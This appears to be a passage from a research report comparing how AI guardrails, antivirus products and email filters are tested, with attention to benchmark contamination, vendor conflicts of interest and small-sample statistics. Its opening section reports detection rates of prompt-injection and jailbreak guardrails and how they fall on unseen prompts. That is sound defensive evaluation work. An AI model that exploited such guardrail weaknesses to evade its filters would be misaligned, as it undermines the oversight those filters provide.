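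GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, while Li and colleagues counted a prompt as blocked if any filter stopped it, including those for hate speech and violence. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 5.7% and 87.2% for AWS, though the two tests also used different prompts.

A guardrail's average detection rate can hide big differences between kinds of harm. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Microsoft's text analysis caught 93% of requests for sexual content and 90% of hate speech, but only 7% of requests for help with hacking. Its overall rate of 52.9% understates how well it would protect a children's website and greatly overstates how well it would protect a coding assistant.

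Language has a smaller effect. In NeuralTrust's jailbreak test, Microsoft's detection rate was 46% in English and 25% in Turkish, and AWS's was 78% in English and 65% in Catalan. Sendín notes that the Dutch word for "how" is spelled like an English insult, so a filter trained on English can flag a polite question. But differences of 13 to 21 points are too small to explain why AWS scored under 6% in one test and over 95% in another.

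### Training on the test

A guardrail can score well on a public test because its makers trained it on the same prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by the makers of one guardrail, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in one public test set also appeared in the guardrail's training data, although the makers had tried to remove them. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections but only 0.07% for its English translation, because the check compared wording and could not recognise translated prompts. A vendor can therefore honestly report that a test is clean even though its guardrail was trained on the same prompts in another language.

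In the most extreme example, from *GuardNet* (2026), a widely used detector from Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but a score of zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But the detector is built to spot prompt injection, and the unseen prompts are harmful and harmless requests, so the test may partly have measured a task the detector was not designed for.

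*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts and suggests that training on public tests is a cause.

Palit and Woods suspected the same thing when the tools did better on a public collection called deepset than on their own prompts. But most of the improvement for Microsoft's Prompt Shields came from deepset's larger share of harmless prompts, about 60% compared with 24% in Palit and Woods's set. A tool that rarely flags anything is right about nearly all harmless prompts. Prompt Shields' accuracy, the share of all prompts it judged correctly, rose from 50% to 77%, while its detection rate rose only from 36% to 39%.

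Even new prompts can favour one product. Waibl and colleagues had an uncensored Mistral model write some of their test prompts, and a small Mistral model then scored 97%, far ahead of its rivals. When another model reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the small model had been responding to the writing style of Mistral models.

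Fixed sets of test prompts also overstate protection against attackers who adapt, as Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* emphasises. Mindgard benefits from this claim because it sells a guardrail-testing service (TechIntelPro, *Mindgard Launches GuardBuster for AI Guardrail Testing*, 2026).

### Products that change after the test

The deepset collection allows an unusually clean comparison because two neutral teams ran the same 662 prompts through the same two tools about a year apart.

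| Tool | Palit and Woods, 2025 | Waibl and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, detection rate | 41.4% | 40.3% |
| LLM Guard, false-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Lakera Guard, detection rate | 70.7% | 91.6% |
| Lakera Guard, false-positive rate | 0.7% | 16.0% |

The results for LLM Guard, which customers download and run themselves, hardly changed between the two tests. Lakera Guard, an online service, caught about 55 more of the 263 attacks in the later test and raised about 61 more false alarms on the 399 harmless prompts. Palit and Woods list it as updated daily, so the vendor may have changed the product or its default threshold. The two teams may also have used different settings.

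The scores of an online service can therefore go out of date within months, and the vendor doesn't have to tell people who read the old test. New comparisons also use old scores. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own system, compares that system with Lakera Guard at false-positive rates taken from earlier papers. For deepset, it uses the 0.7% reported by Palit and Woods. If Lakera's rate is now closer to 16%, the comparison describes a version of Lakera Guard that customers can no longer buy.

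### Platform tools against specialists in neutral tests

The argument that buyers who cannot judge quality lower protection holds only if the convenient tool is worse. Only testers who sell neither kind of tool can give fair evidence on whether it is, and they have tested few pairs. The fullest results come from Palit and Woods, who compared Microsoft's Prompt Shields with two specialist products. Each cell again shows the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

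| Test prompts | Microsoft Prompt Shields | Lakera Guard | Calypso AI Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own 500 prompts | 36.4%, 6.6% | 50.1%, 5.7% | 30.0%, 8.2% |
| The same, with the application's instructions added | 48.0%, 7.4% | 70.9%, 14.0% | 31.9%, 9.9% |
| Deepset | 38.9%, 0.0% | 70.7%, 0.7% | 44.4%, 7.2% |

Lakera Guard caught 14 to 32 percentage points more of the attacks than Microsoft's Prompt Shields, and it also raised fewer false alarms on the 500 prompts without added instructions. Calypso's product caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than Prompt Shields in the first two tests. A buyer who switched from Prompt Shields to a specialist's product could have gotten better or worse protection, depending on the specialist.

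Wavestone found the three cloud companies' guardrails among the best performers in its test, ahead of several open-source tools. All three companies charge by the amount of text, but their cloud customers can switch the guardrails on without a new supplier. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard caught far more harmful requests than Microsoft's text analysis but had roughly 12 times the false-positive rate.

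These results are evidence of a gap between one strong specialist and Microsoft, at particular dates and settings. Neither academic team tested the cloud guardrails of AWS and Google, so the results provide little evidence about them. Buyers can also choose guardrails that anyone can download, and several of these did better than Lakera Guard and Microsoft on both measures for ordinary harmful requests. A company needs staff and computing power to run one, but the software's price is not a guide to its quality.

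A general-purpose model may be the better guardrail for some jobs. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in legal contracts. Two Claude models caught about four times as many of the attacks as the best dedicated guardrails did, with fewer false alarms. Waibl and colleagues found instead that dedicated detectors lead on prompt injection, but they asked the general-purpose models whether a message was harmful. The contract study asked about the target and effect of an instruction, which suits prompt injection better.

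### What a buyer can learn

Buyers can learn a good deal about downloadable guardrails from published tests, because neutral researchers can test the software without the maker's cooperation and the version stays the same. But most evidence on online services comes from interested parties. Waibl and colleagues could not reach two commercial guardrails during their evaluation, and some vendors' free tiers allow too few requests to complete the test once.

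Buyers can run their own trials, but Mindgard observes that many lack the expertise to write realistic attacks and ask the vendor how to test. The vendor then influences the test as well as the product. Vendors routinely claim to detect at least 95% of attacks, but almost any guardrail can reach that rate on some test.

Professional laboratories, which have long tested antivirus software, are beginning to test guardrails. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test by SecureIQLab with a publication date of 20 July 2026. AMTSO, the antivirus industry's body for testing standards, requires laboratories to announce their plans in advance. SecureIQLab has also evaluated individual products. According to TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026), adding F5's guardrails to its other security products raised the score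 for protecting language models from 19% to 97%. F5's guardrail was therefore better than none on that test, but the result doesn't help buyers choose between F5 and a rival.

Another laboratory, NSS Labs, plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but to test each product only on the features its vendor documents. A product with few documented features could therefore score well, so buyers would have to compare the features tested as well as the scores. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the laboratory published a white paper on its approach with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. All three sell guardrails that such a test would rank. Their support may help the laboratory get access to closed products, which Palit and Woods lacked, but it also gives buyers a reason to ask who decides what the test contains.

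## Endpoint security: a bundled product measured over time

Endpoint security protects individual computers from intruders and malicious software (malware). It is the best available comparison for AI safety tools because a platform vendor's free product has competed with specialists' products for more than 15 years, and outside laboratories have tested them side by side.

Microsoft released Security Essentials in 2009 for Windows XP, Vista and 7, according to AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory. The product was free, but users had to install it themselves. Microsoft then built the protection into Windows 8 under the name Windows Defender, so users no longer had to install it, and renamed it Microsoft Defender Antivirus in 2020.

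### How the laboratories test

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test March-June 2013* (2013) explains the test procedure. The staff collect web addresses that spread malware and try each one on a computer without antivirus software to check that the attack works. They then open the address on a set of identical computers, each running a different product on its default settings. If a product asks the user what to do, the testers choose to allow the program. A computer counts as compromised if the malware runs or makes harmful changes to the system, but a product that asked the user loses only half a point. The staff reset every computer before the next attack. They also check for false alarms, using about 1,000 popular websites and 2,000 ordinary programs.

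AV-TEST, a German laboratory, similarly tests products with their default settings and lets them update themselves and consult their makers' online services, as it explained in a report on 24 products (AV-TEST, 2012). It now awards up to six points each for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability, a score that mostly reflects false alarms.

### Microsoft's scores from 2012 to 2026

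The table compares Microsoft's product with its rivals in the same tests. The June 2012 scores come from AV-TEST (2012), the late 2012 figures from news reports by Guru3D and TechSpot, and the 2019 figures from PC Gamer's *Recent antivirus testing found Windows Defender to be a top performer*. The early 2026 results come from a forum discussion that quotes the laboratory's report, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

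| Date | Laboratory and measure | Microsoft | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | AV-TEST, protection score out of 6 | 2.5 | Bitdefender, Kaspersky and F-Secure 5.5; ESET and McAfee 3.5 |
| Autumn 2012 | AV-TEST, share of new malware caught | 64% | 89% on average |
| December 2012 | AV-TEST, share of new malware caught | 78% | 92% on average |
| March–June 2013 | AV-Comparatives, share of attacks blocked | 92.5% | 99.9% for the best, 98.7% for the middle one |
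| About 2019 | AV-TEST, share of new malware caught | 100% | 97.1% on average |
| February–May 2026 | AV-Comparatives, share of attacks blocked | 99% | ESET 98.5% |

In the 2013 test, Microsoft let through 147 of 1,972 attacks, while Bitdefender and Kaspersky each let through two. Microsoft came 21st out of 22 products. It raised no false alarms, compared with 24 for Bitdefender and 31 for McAfee, so some buyers might have preferred it. But Kaspersky raised only one, so buyers did not have to accept many false alarms to get good protection.

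Being free does not explain Microsoft's weak scores. In AV-TEST's June 2012 round, Check Point's free ZoneAlarm scored 5.5 for protection, while the free products from Microsoft and Lavasoft each scored 2.5.

AV-TEST published a score for Microsoft's consumer or business product every two months from February 2013 to April 2026, for a total of 80 rounds.

| Year | Average protection score out of 6 | Range |
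|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.6 | 0–2 |
| 2014 | 0.1 | 0–0.5 |
| 2015 | 2.0 | 0–4.5 |
| 2016 | 3.5 | 3–4.5 |
| 2017 | 5.3 | 4.5–6 |
| 2018–2025 | 5.9 | 5.5–6 |
| 2026, two rounds | 6.0 | 6 |

Since December 2017, Microsoft has had full marks for protection in 41 of 51 rounds and has never scored below 5.5.

A product could stop most new malware and still get a low protection score. At the end of 2012, Microsoft's product caught 71% of new malware in one month and 78% in the next, which earned it 1.5 points out of 6, according to Softpedia's *Security Essentials is one of the three products that failed the test* (2013). Its total was 10 points out of 18, one short of a certificate. A year later it scored zero for protection, 5 for performance and 6 for usability, for a total of 11, so a buyer who looked only at totals would have seen a slight improvement.

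Even the weak product was far better than nothing. Under the coverage calculation in the discussion of bundling, using AV-Comparatives' 2013 figures, it lowered average protection only if more than about 93% of its users would otherwise have had one of the best products. Using AV-TEST's autumn 2012 figures, it did so only if more than about 72% would otherwise have had an average product.

### Why scores near 100% no longer separate products

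By the sample-size formula given earlier for guardrails, about 100 attacks per product would have been enough to detect the gap between 92.5% and 99.9%, but telling 99% from 98.5% takes about 7,700. The early 2026 test used 400 attacks, so Microsoft's score corresponds to four misses and ESET's to six. Two equally good products that each miss five attacks on average would differ by two or more misses in over 60% of such tests.

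AV-Comparatives warns in its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* that differences in small tests may not reflect real differences in protection, so it groups products into clusters and treats those in the same cluster as equally effective. A few attacks can still determine which cluster a product falls into. In the *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of 20 products received the highest award, including those from Microsoft, Avast, Bitdefender and Kaspersky, but ESET is not among the seven.

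A product can also score 100% and still miss some malware. The 100% in about 2019 was based on 307 samples of new malware, and a product that misses one in 200 would catch all 307 about one time in five. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) cautions that a product with 100% has only blocked all the widespread malware in that test and may not stop every threat on the web.

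Certificates separate products even less. In July 2026, AV-Comparatives approved 15 of 16 business products, including those of Microsoft and the specialist CrowdStrike, according to a press release republished by J-Stories. One condition was blocking at least 90% of attacks in the real-world test. Microsoft's 2013 score of 92.5% would have met that condition, though it was next to last among consumer products.

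The laboratories do find differences when they make the test harder. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives ran 10,000 malware samples against each product. With an internet connection, Microsoft's Defender was in the top group. Without one, it detected 89.2%, while several rivals detected 98.6%, so Defender missed nearly eight times as many samples as they did. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* attributes this to Defender's heavy reliance on Microsoft's online services. The difference matters to someone working on a ship or inside a closed company network, but hardly at all to most home users.

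### Who pays the laboratories

AV-Comparatives does not charge readers for its reports. The Austrian state paid for part of the real-world test in 2013, and AV-TEST carries out commissioned tests. Vendors are the other obvious source of money, and they have a strong reason to take part in the tests. The Microsoft Virus Initiative gives makers of antivirus software deep access to Windows, but they must hold a certificate from a recognised laboratory, such as AV-Comparatives, to remain members.

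This arrangement helps buyers because Microsoft's rivals have to show at least a minimum of quality. But it also lets Microsoft, the largest competitor in the market, help decide which tests the others must pass, and it gives the laboratories a reason to keep vendors willing to come back.

Publication rules can also protect vendors. In 2013, AV-Comparatives published the result of every product. In its 2026 test of tools that detect intrusions, described below, it named only the nine products that earned a certificate and gave the other vendors private feedback (AV-Comparatives, 2026). Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne are not among the nine, but a buyer cannot tell whether they failed or never entered.

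### Evidence from real users' computers

According to a Microsoft blog post on field studies, automated laboratory tests do not account for how users behave or the environment in which they work. Someone who visits few risky websites may never encounter an attack that a weaker product would miss, and someone who ignores warnings may be infected even with a good product.

Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, borrowed a method from medicine to deal with this. They followed 50 people for four months between October 2011 and April 2012. They chose the participants at random from students and employees at a Montreal university, grouped by age, gender, status and field. Each participant used a laptop with the same version of Windows, the same premium Trend Micro antivirus product and a set of monitoring programs.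 The researchers collected the logs, interviewed participants every month and investigated every possible infection, including those the antivirus software had missed.

The study shows that such a trial is feasible, but it was better suited to finding out which people were most at risk than to judging products. All 50 participants had the same antivirus software, so the trial could not show how much protection the software gave or whether a rival would have given more. A trial that compared products would have to be much larger. If 10% of one product's users and 5% of another's were infected during the study, researchers would need more than 430 people per product to detect the difference reliably.

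Cheaper study designs reach more people. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe a 55-day study from 2009 by the security company SurfRight, which covered more than 100,000 computers. SurfRight's own scanner recorded what the installed antivirus software had missed. People who run an extra scanner may already suspect an infection, so they are probably not typical users. The 2016 conference talk *Are They Real?* proposed following products' actual customers over long periods instead.

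Installed software may also not be working. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) lists ways a protected computer can still be exposed. It may be missing from the security team's inventory, have lost contact with the central service, or be running an outdated version. Laboratories rule out all three because they update each product before each attack. A built-in product probably has an advantage here, since it needs no installation or renewal, but laboratory tests cannot measure it.

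### What happened to the specialists

HuffPost's *The World's Most-Used Security Software Fails Another Security Test* (2013) cites an estimate by the software company OPSWAT that Microsoft had 37% of the antivirus market in North America and 20% worldwide. Microsoft's antivirus was the most popular in the world in the month it failed AV-TEST's certification for the second time in a row. So millions of people used a product that freely available tests had shown to be among the weakest. Either they did not know about the tests or they did not think the difference was worth paying for. Market shares cannot show which, or how many of these users had no antivirus before.

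Even so, many specialists survived. Of the 21 brands that AV-Comparatives tested beside Microsoft in 2013, 12 were also in its 2026 consumer test, along with seven that weren't in the 2013 test. At least two of the nine missing brands, Fortinet and AhnLab, were in business product tests in 2025 or 2026. Surviving brands may not be independent, since Broadcom now owns both Symantec and Carbon Black. Their survival also doesn't show whether their makers still earn enough to pay for research.

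Some specialists also relied on distribution. According to the newsletter freshfromcache, McAfee's annual report describes placing 30-day trials on new computers, and the trials are paid placements. Some buyers may have kept McAfee after the trial because it was already installed, just as others stayed with Microsoft's product.

Other companies moved to endpoint detection and response (EDR). Traditional antivirus software mainly decides whether to block a file or web page. EDR records what programs do on a computer, raises an alarm when their actions look like an intrusion, and helps security staff investigate. It can catch an intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary administrative programs, and so leaves no malicious file to find. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne are two of the best-known EDR specialists.

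Microsoft also competes there. *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader* (Lefferts, 2026) announced in October 2026 that the research firm IDC had put the company in its top category for large businesses' endpoint security. Such rankings are analysts' judgements of whole companies and products, so they don't replace a detection rate.

Specialists have thus lost their clear lead against ordinary malware, but they keep some advantages. In *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?*, written for AV-Comparatives, Thomas Uhlemann notes that Microsoft's filter for dangerous web addresses works best in its own browser and mail programs, whereas many rivals' filters work in any browser. SE Labs, a British laboratory, also tests products against hand-built targeted attacks. The freshfromcache newsletter reports that only Kaspersky and Malwarebytes stopped all of them, while Defender and most of the others missed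 a few. A newsletter is a weak source for this, and the result is as unfavourable to the average specialist as to Microsoft.

Uhlemann also argues against everyone relying on one product, and points to several flaws in Defender that the US government listed in May 2026 as ones attackers were already exploiting. AV-Comparatives has an interest in this argument, because it would have little to compare if everybody used Defender. Specialist vendors can also cause failures across many customers at once, as when a fault in CrowdStrike's EDR product led to a global outage on 19 July 2024.

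### Why the bundled product improved

Microsoft dates the improvement to 2015, which is consistent with AV-TEST's results. Microsoft's protection score rose from 0.5 in June of that year to 3 in August, when AV-TEST tested Security Essentials, the older product for Windows 7. Windows Defender scored 3.5 in October. Because both products improved at almost the same time, the cause was probably something they shared, such as the detection software or Microsoft's online services, and not a new version of Windows.

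Bad publicity alone was not enough to improve the product. bit-tech's *Microsoft Security Essentials fails AV-TEST again* (2013) reports that in January 2013 Microsoft promised to do better but suggested that the test was a little unfair. The product's protection score stayed at 2 or below for the next two and a half years. The tests may still have mattered by giving Microsoft's engineers a target and, once the results improved, giving the company something to advertise. PC Gamer quotes a Microsoft blog post that cites both laboratories as evidence of the company's progress.

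Scale is another plausible cause. AV-Comparatives says online services and data on file reputation are a major reason modern protection has improved, and a company that sees attacks on hundreds of millions of computers has more of this data. A recent example is the ClickFix attack, in which a fake error message persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Microsoft says these attacks made up 12.8% of the intrusions it observed in the year to June 2026. It is now sending a defence against them to every device that runs Defender Antivirus. But Microsoft already had a fifth of the world market in 2013 and still scored badly, so a large user base helps only when the vendor invests in using it.

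Competition is the hardest of the three to test. Uhlemann credits it with driving new methods, such as the detection of suspicious behaviour, which Microsoft could then adopt. Specialists' scores also made Microsoft's look poor, since 92.5% might have looked good without Bitdefender's two misses out of 1,972 for comparison. But Microsoft's product hardly improved between 2012 and 2015, when it faced the same rivals. We can't observe Microsoft without competitors, so the record doesn't show how good Defender would be today without them.

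The delay counts against Dana and Spier's argument that customers can discipline a company with large profits from other products. Microsoft had such profits, and newspapers reported its failures, yet it offered weak protection for at least three years. Its customers were unlikely to give up Windows over a poor antivirus program they could replace for free.

### MITRE's evaluations and the vendors that left

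The usual laboratory tests are less informative about EDR, because an intrusion has many steps and a product may notice some and miss others. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs programmes for the US government, offers a more detailed test. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. For its ATT&CK Evaluations, it picks one or more known groups of attackers each year and imitates their intrusions step by step on a practice network. MITRE then publishes what each product detected, but it does not rank the products. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that vendors take part voluntarily.

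Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, all withdrew from the 2025 round. Each said, in nearly the same words, that it wanted to concentrate on its own products. Their departure attracted the most attention, but a comparison of MITRE's list of participants for 2024 with Techzine's list for 2025 shows that in total 11 of the 19 did not return, including Bitdefender, Cisco and Trellix. Three companies that had not been in the 2024 round joined, including CrowdStrike.

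Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave other reasons for the withdrawals in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Taking part requires a lot of staff time from vendors, and MITRE may have made the 2025 test, which included attacks on cloud services for the first time, too hard. MITRE had also let lapse the forum where it discussed each test's aims with vendors. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, which is developing its own EDR product, added that MITRE had begun to count alerts in 2024. Until then, a product could look good by raising an alarm about nearly everything.

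Others thought the evaluations had become marketing. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its withdrawal, it also boasted of 100% detection in the two previous rounds. A vendor with a perfect score has a reason to stop taking part, because it cannot do better next time and may do worse. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives in the 2025 round. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that a vendor making such a claim is probably showing only the favourable parts of its results, using unrealistic settings, or treating a learning exercise as a contest.

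Some of the absent companies had strong earlier results, so it would be too harsh to assume the worst about every vendor that withdraws, as Grossman's apple-box argument implies buyers should. The withdrawals still matter, because famous vendors can do without the publicity and a voluntary test may therefore lose the products that most buyers are considering.

MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It set up an advisory council in February 2026, and MITRE (2026) promised a single scoring system for that year's round, with "no vendor-controlled results". *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs launched a rival test, PIVOT, in September 2026. SE Labs staff imitate known groups of attackers from the first break-in to the end of the intrusion. The research firms Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes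 the results, expected in January 2027. Palo Alto Networks, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos have joined. SE Labs has not named Microsoft or SentinelOne as participants.

Microsoft still takes part in outside testing. It was in SE Labs' ordinary endpoint test, which AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists as published on 18 August, and it remains in AV-TEST's and AV-Comparatives' tests.

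### Where the comparison with AI safety tools breaks down

Endpoint tests have a clear definition of failure, which guardrail tests lack. Testers can run a piece of malware on an unprotected computer and see whether it takes over. They can also collect thousands of samples from the web, because criminals send the same malware to many people. Guardrail testers disagree about what counts as an attack, and a prompt injection that works against one company's agent may do nothing to another's.

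Missed malware also leaves traces that a second scanner can find weeks later, as in SurfRight's study. This is rarely possible with a guardrail's misses. Insurers can sometimes connect a break-in to the security product that failed to stop it, but few companies would recognise a guardrail's failure well enough to make a claim.

Endpoint product testing has had time to mature. AV-TEST's 80 rounds showed that a product was weak and later that it had improved. No guardrail has a comparable record. Even if the same laboratory repeated one of the guardrail tests next year, two results would not be enough to show a trend. If a cloud provider's free guardrail is now as weak as Microsoft's antivirus program was in 2013, buyers have no series of tests that would show this or show when it had caught up.

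## Email security: test scores and insurance claims

Laboratories measure how many attacks an email security product stops, but buyers care about the money they lose. Insurers can supply some of the missing evidence about losses, because they know which email products their customers use and which customers later make a claim.

### How companies buy email filtering

Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace include an email filter for spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Microsoft calls its basic filter Exchange Online Protection and also sells a stronger one, Defender for Office 365.

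Specialist vendors sell two kinds of extra protection. A gateway receives a company's email before Microsoft or Google does and blocks what looks harmful. An add-on connects to the mailboxes and removes harmful messages that the built-in filter missed. Radicati Group's *Secure Email* (2025) names Barracuda, Mimecast, Proofpoint and Sophos among the leading vendors, alongside Microsoft. Like the guardrail in a cloud contract, the built-in filter seems free, so a specialist's product has to be better by enough to justify its price.

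### Claims by email product

The insurers At-Bay and Coalition have both compared claims by email product. Both also sell or promote security services, so they gain when readers decide they need better protection. At-Bay sells email monitoring and gives many policyholders its own fraud-detection tool. Coalition says in its *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) that its customers make 73% fewer claims than the industry average, and credits this to its combination of insurance and security advice.

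The newest figures come from At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy-years (one policy-year is one company insured for one year). Email was the starting point of 52% of claims in 2025 and 82% of financial fraud claims, but of no ransomware claims. At-Bay attributes the absence of ransomware claims that began with email partly to filters, which have become better at removing openly dangerous messages. Attackers also moved to remote-access tools, where they found more openings. Many of the messages that still cause losses are polite, plausible requests to pay an invoice into a new bank account.

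Coalition's newest report covers one year and more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. These policyholders made claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

At-Bay ranks email products in a separate series of reports. Its *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* summarises the latest edition, from October 2025, which covers 100,000 policy-years. The previous edition, *2024 InsurSec Rankings*, covers 55,000 policy-years. For the oldest edition, Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* analysed about 40,000 policies.

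The table shows each product's claim rate as a percentage of the average, so lower is better. The Google and Microsoft rows cover only companies without a specialist filter.

| Product | Mid-2018 to May 2022 | 2021 to mid-2024 | 2021 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace alone | 59 | 46 | 71 |
| Microsoft 365 alone | 118 | 145 | 113 |
| Mimecast | 78 | 63 | In the top three |
| Proofpoint | 106 | 89 | In the top three |
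| Sophos | 85 | 164 | First |
| Intermedia | 89 | 102 | Below the top three |
| Appriver | 94 | 134 | Below the top three |
| Barracuda | 118 | 128 | Below the top three |

Google's customers had the lowest claim rate of any email provider's customers in every edition. Companies on Microsoft 365 claimed twice as often as Google's customers in the oldest edition, 3.2 times as often in the next, and 1.6 times as often in the newest. The ratio fell in the newest edition because the claim rate more than tripled in a year among Google's customers, while it rose 65% among Microsoft's and 53% among companies with a specialist filter.

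Coalition found a similar difference in the first half of 2023. Companies on Microsoft 365 were 133% more likely to make a claim than companies on Google Workspace, according to Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters*. InsurTech Insights' *Cyber Insurance Claims More Frequent and Serious in 2023, Says Coalition* adds that companies running their own Microsoft Exchange server were nearly three times as likely to claim.

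A third account of the same report, BetaNews' *Cyber insurance claims for ransomware reach record high*, gives Google's customers only a 25% lower risk of email fraud and a 10% lower risk of ransomware. These are two of the main kinds of claim, so the figures are hard to reconcile with a 133% difference, which means that Google's customers made 57% fewer claims overall. The smaller figures may adjust for company size or compare Google's customers with the average policyholder.

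### Small numbers and changing definitions

The specialists' ranking is much less stable than Google's lead. Sophos ranked second of six, then last, then first. At-Bay warned that Sophos's 2024 result came from a small sample, and results from small samples can vary widely by chance. A vendor with 1,000 insured customers and a true claim rate of 1.4% a year would expect 14 claims, but in about 19 years out of 20 the number would fall between 7 and 21. So the same product could score 50 one year and 150 the next. At-Bay calls the differences it found statistically significant, but readers can't check this because it does not publish the number of claims for each product.

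The published rates are also hard to interpret. The 2024 edition gives an average email claim rate of 0.116% with no time period. If it were a yearly rate, 55,000 policy-years would have produced only 64 claims. But At-Bay recovered $61 million in stolen funds in 18 of those months, and the average theft in 2023 was $219,000, so there must have been at least 280 thefts. A monthly rate, about 1.4% a year, would fit better. The ratios between products hold either way, but the percentages are not safely comparable with Coalition's 1.54%.

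The definition of an email claim changed too. In the 2024 edition, it is a claim in which the attacker got in through email, even if the message only persuaded someone to do something harmful. Tyra also counted network attacks on a company's own mail server, which raises the rate for Exchange because companies that rent their email from Google or Microsoft have no such server.

### Why equally good filters can have different claim rates

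Companies choose their email products, and the ones that choose a specialist may differ in other ways that affect claims. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, is a good example. Suppose 1% of companies that use it make a claim each year, compared with 3% of companies that don't. If 80% of specialists' customers use it but only 50% of companies with built-in filters do, the claims per 1,000 companies are

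specialist: 800 × 1% + 200 × 3% = 14

built-in: 500 × 1% + 500 × 3% = 20

The specialists' customers make 30% fewer claims even though the filters work equally well. A company that bought a specialist's filter because of these figures would gain nothing, and would have done better to turn on multi-factor login.

Differences in login security could explain some of the gaps in At-Bay's data more easily than others. If the claim rate were 1% for customers with multi-factor login and 3% for those without it, and 90% of Google's customers and 55% of Microsoft's used multi-factor login, the two groups' claim rates would be 1.2% and 1.9%. The ratio would be about 1.6, as in the newest edition. But the ratio could not exceed 3 under the same assumption, even if every Google customer used multi-factor login and no Microsoft customer did, so the 3.2 in the 2024 edition needs some further explanation.

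The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make a useful filter look worse than none. Suppose a specialist's filter prevents a quarter of the claims its customers would otherwise make, but those customers bought it because they receive 1.5 times as many attacks as other companies. Their claim rate is then 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times that of other companies.

Tyra found that companies with a specialist filter made more claims overall than companies without one. Tyra attributed this to company size, since many companies without a filter are too small to interest attackers, and called directly comparing the two groups "invalid and misleading". At-Bay adjusted its product rankings for company size, industry and location, but not for how customers had configured their filters. Tyra was also unsure whether Google's lead reflected better security, because attackers may prefer Microsoft 365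 for its larger market share and richer customers.

Many claims also depend on things no filter controls. Financial fraud made up 72% of At-Bay's email claims in the first half of 2024. In about 30% of fraud cases, the criminals had broken into the mailbox of a supplier or partner rather than the insured company's. The fraudulent request then came from a genuine address and concerned a payment that both sides expected. A phone call to the supplier would stop such a fraud more reliably than a better filter, so a low claim rate may partly reflect how carefully accountants check payment requests.

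### Tests of email filters

Tests avoid these problems because every filter faces the same messages. SE Labs sends both simulated attacks and legitimate messages. In its *Email Security Services* (2024), the specialist product Trend Vision One clearly beat Google Workspace Enterprise Plus and an open-source add-on. The Mainstream's *Trellix email security ranked #1 in latest SE labs email security test* reports that Trellix, another specialist, scored 100% in an SE Labs test and beat both Microsoft and Google. The article reproduces Trellix's announcement, and vendors rarely announce tests they lose.

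An earlier SE Labs test shows how much settings matter. Microsoft (2022) reported that its Defender for Office 365 blocked 97% of the emails that contained threats but correctly identified only 73% of legitimate emails. Microsoft had chosen stricter settings than usual because the test concentrated on executives' accounts. The total score of 89% equals the average of the two rates when threats count twice as much as legitimate mail. A company that risks losing customer orders to the junk folder might give legitimate mail more weight.

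Virus Bulletin, another testing organisation, measures what a specialist product adds to Microsoft's basic filter. Its *VB ESA* (2026), which first ran from 2 to 18 May 2026, gives each add-on only the messages that the filter has already let through. The test doesn't measure the gain for companies that also pay for Defender for Office 365.

Microsoft publishes its own comparison based on customers' real email. It reports that Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best gateway between February and April 2026, and that add-ons running on top of Defender improved the detection of malicious email by only 0.13% on average (Microsoft, 2026).

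These figures have two weaknesses besides Microsoft's interest in them. Microsoft counts missed threats per 1,000 users, so a gateway whose customers receive more attacks will show more misses even if it works just as well. Microsoft also uses its own threat data, so an attack it never recognised probably doesn't count as a miss for any product.

The 0.13% may also matter more than it seems. If a company receives 10,000 malicious emails and Defender blocks 99.5% of them, 50 get through. An add-on that raises the detection rate by 0.13 percentage points would catch 13 of those 50, about a quarter. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much those 13 emails would have cost the company.

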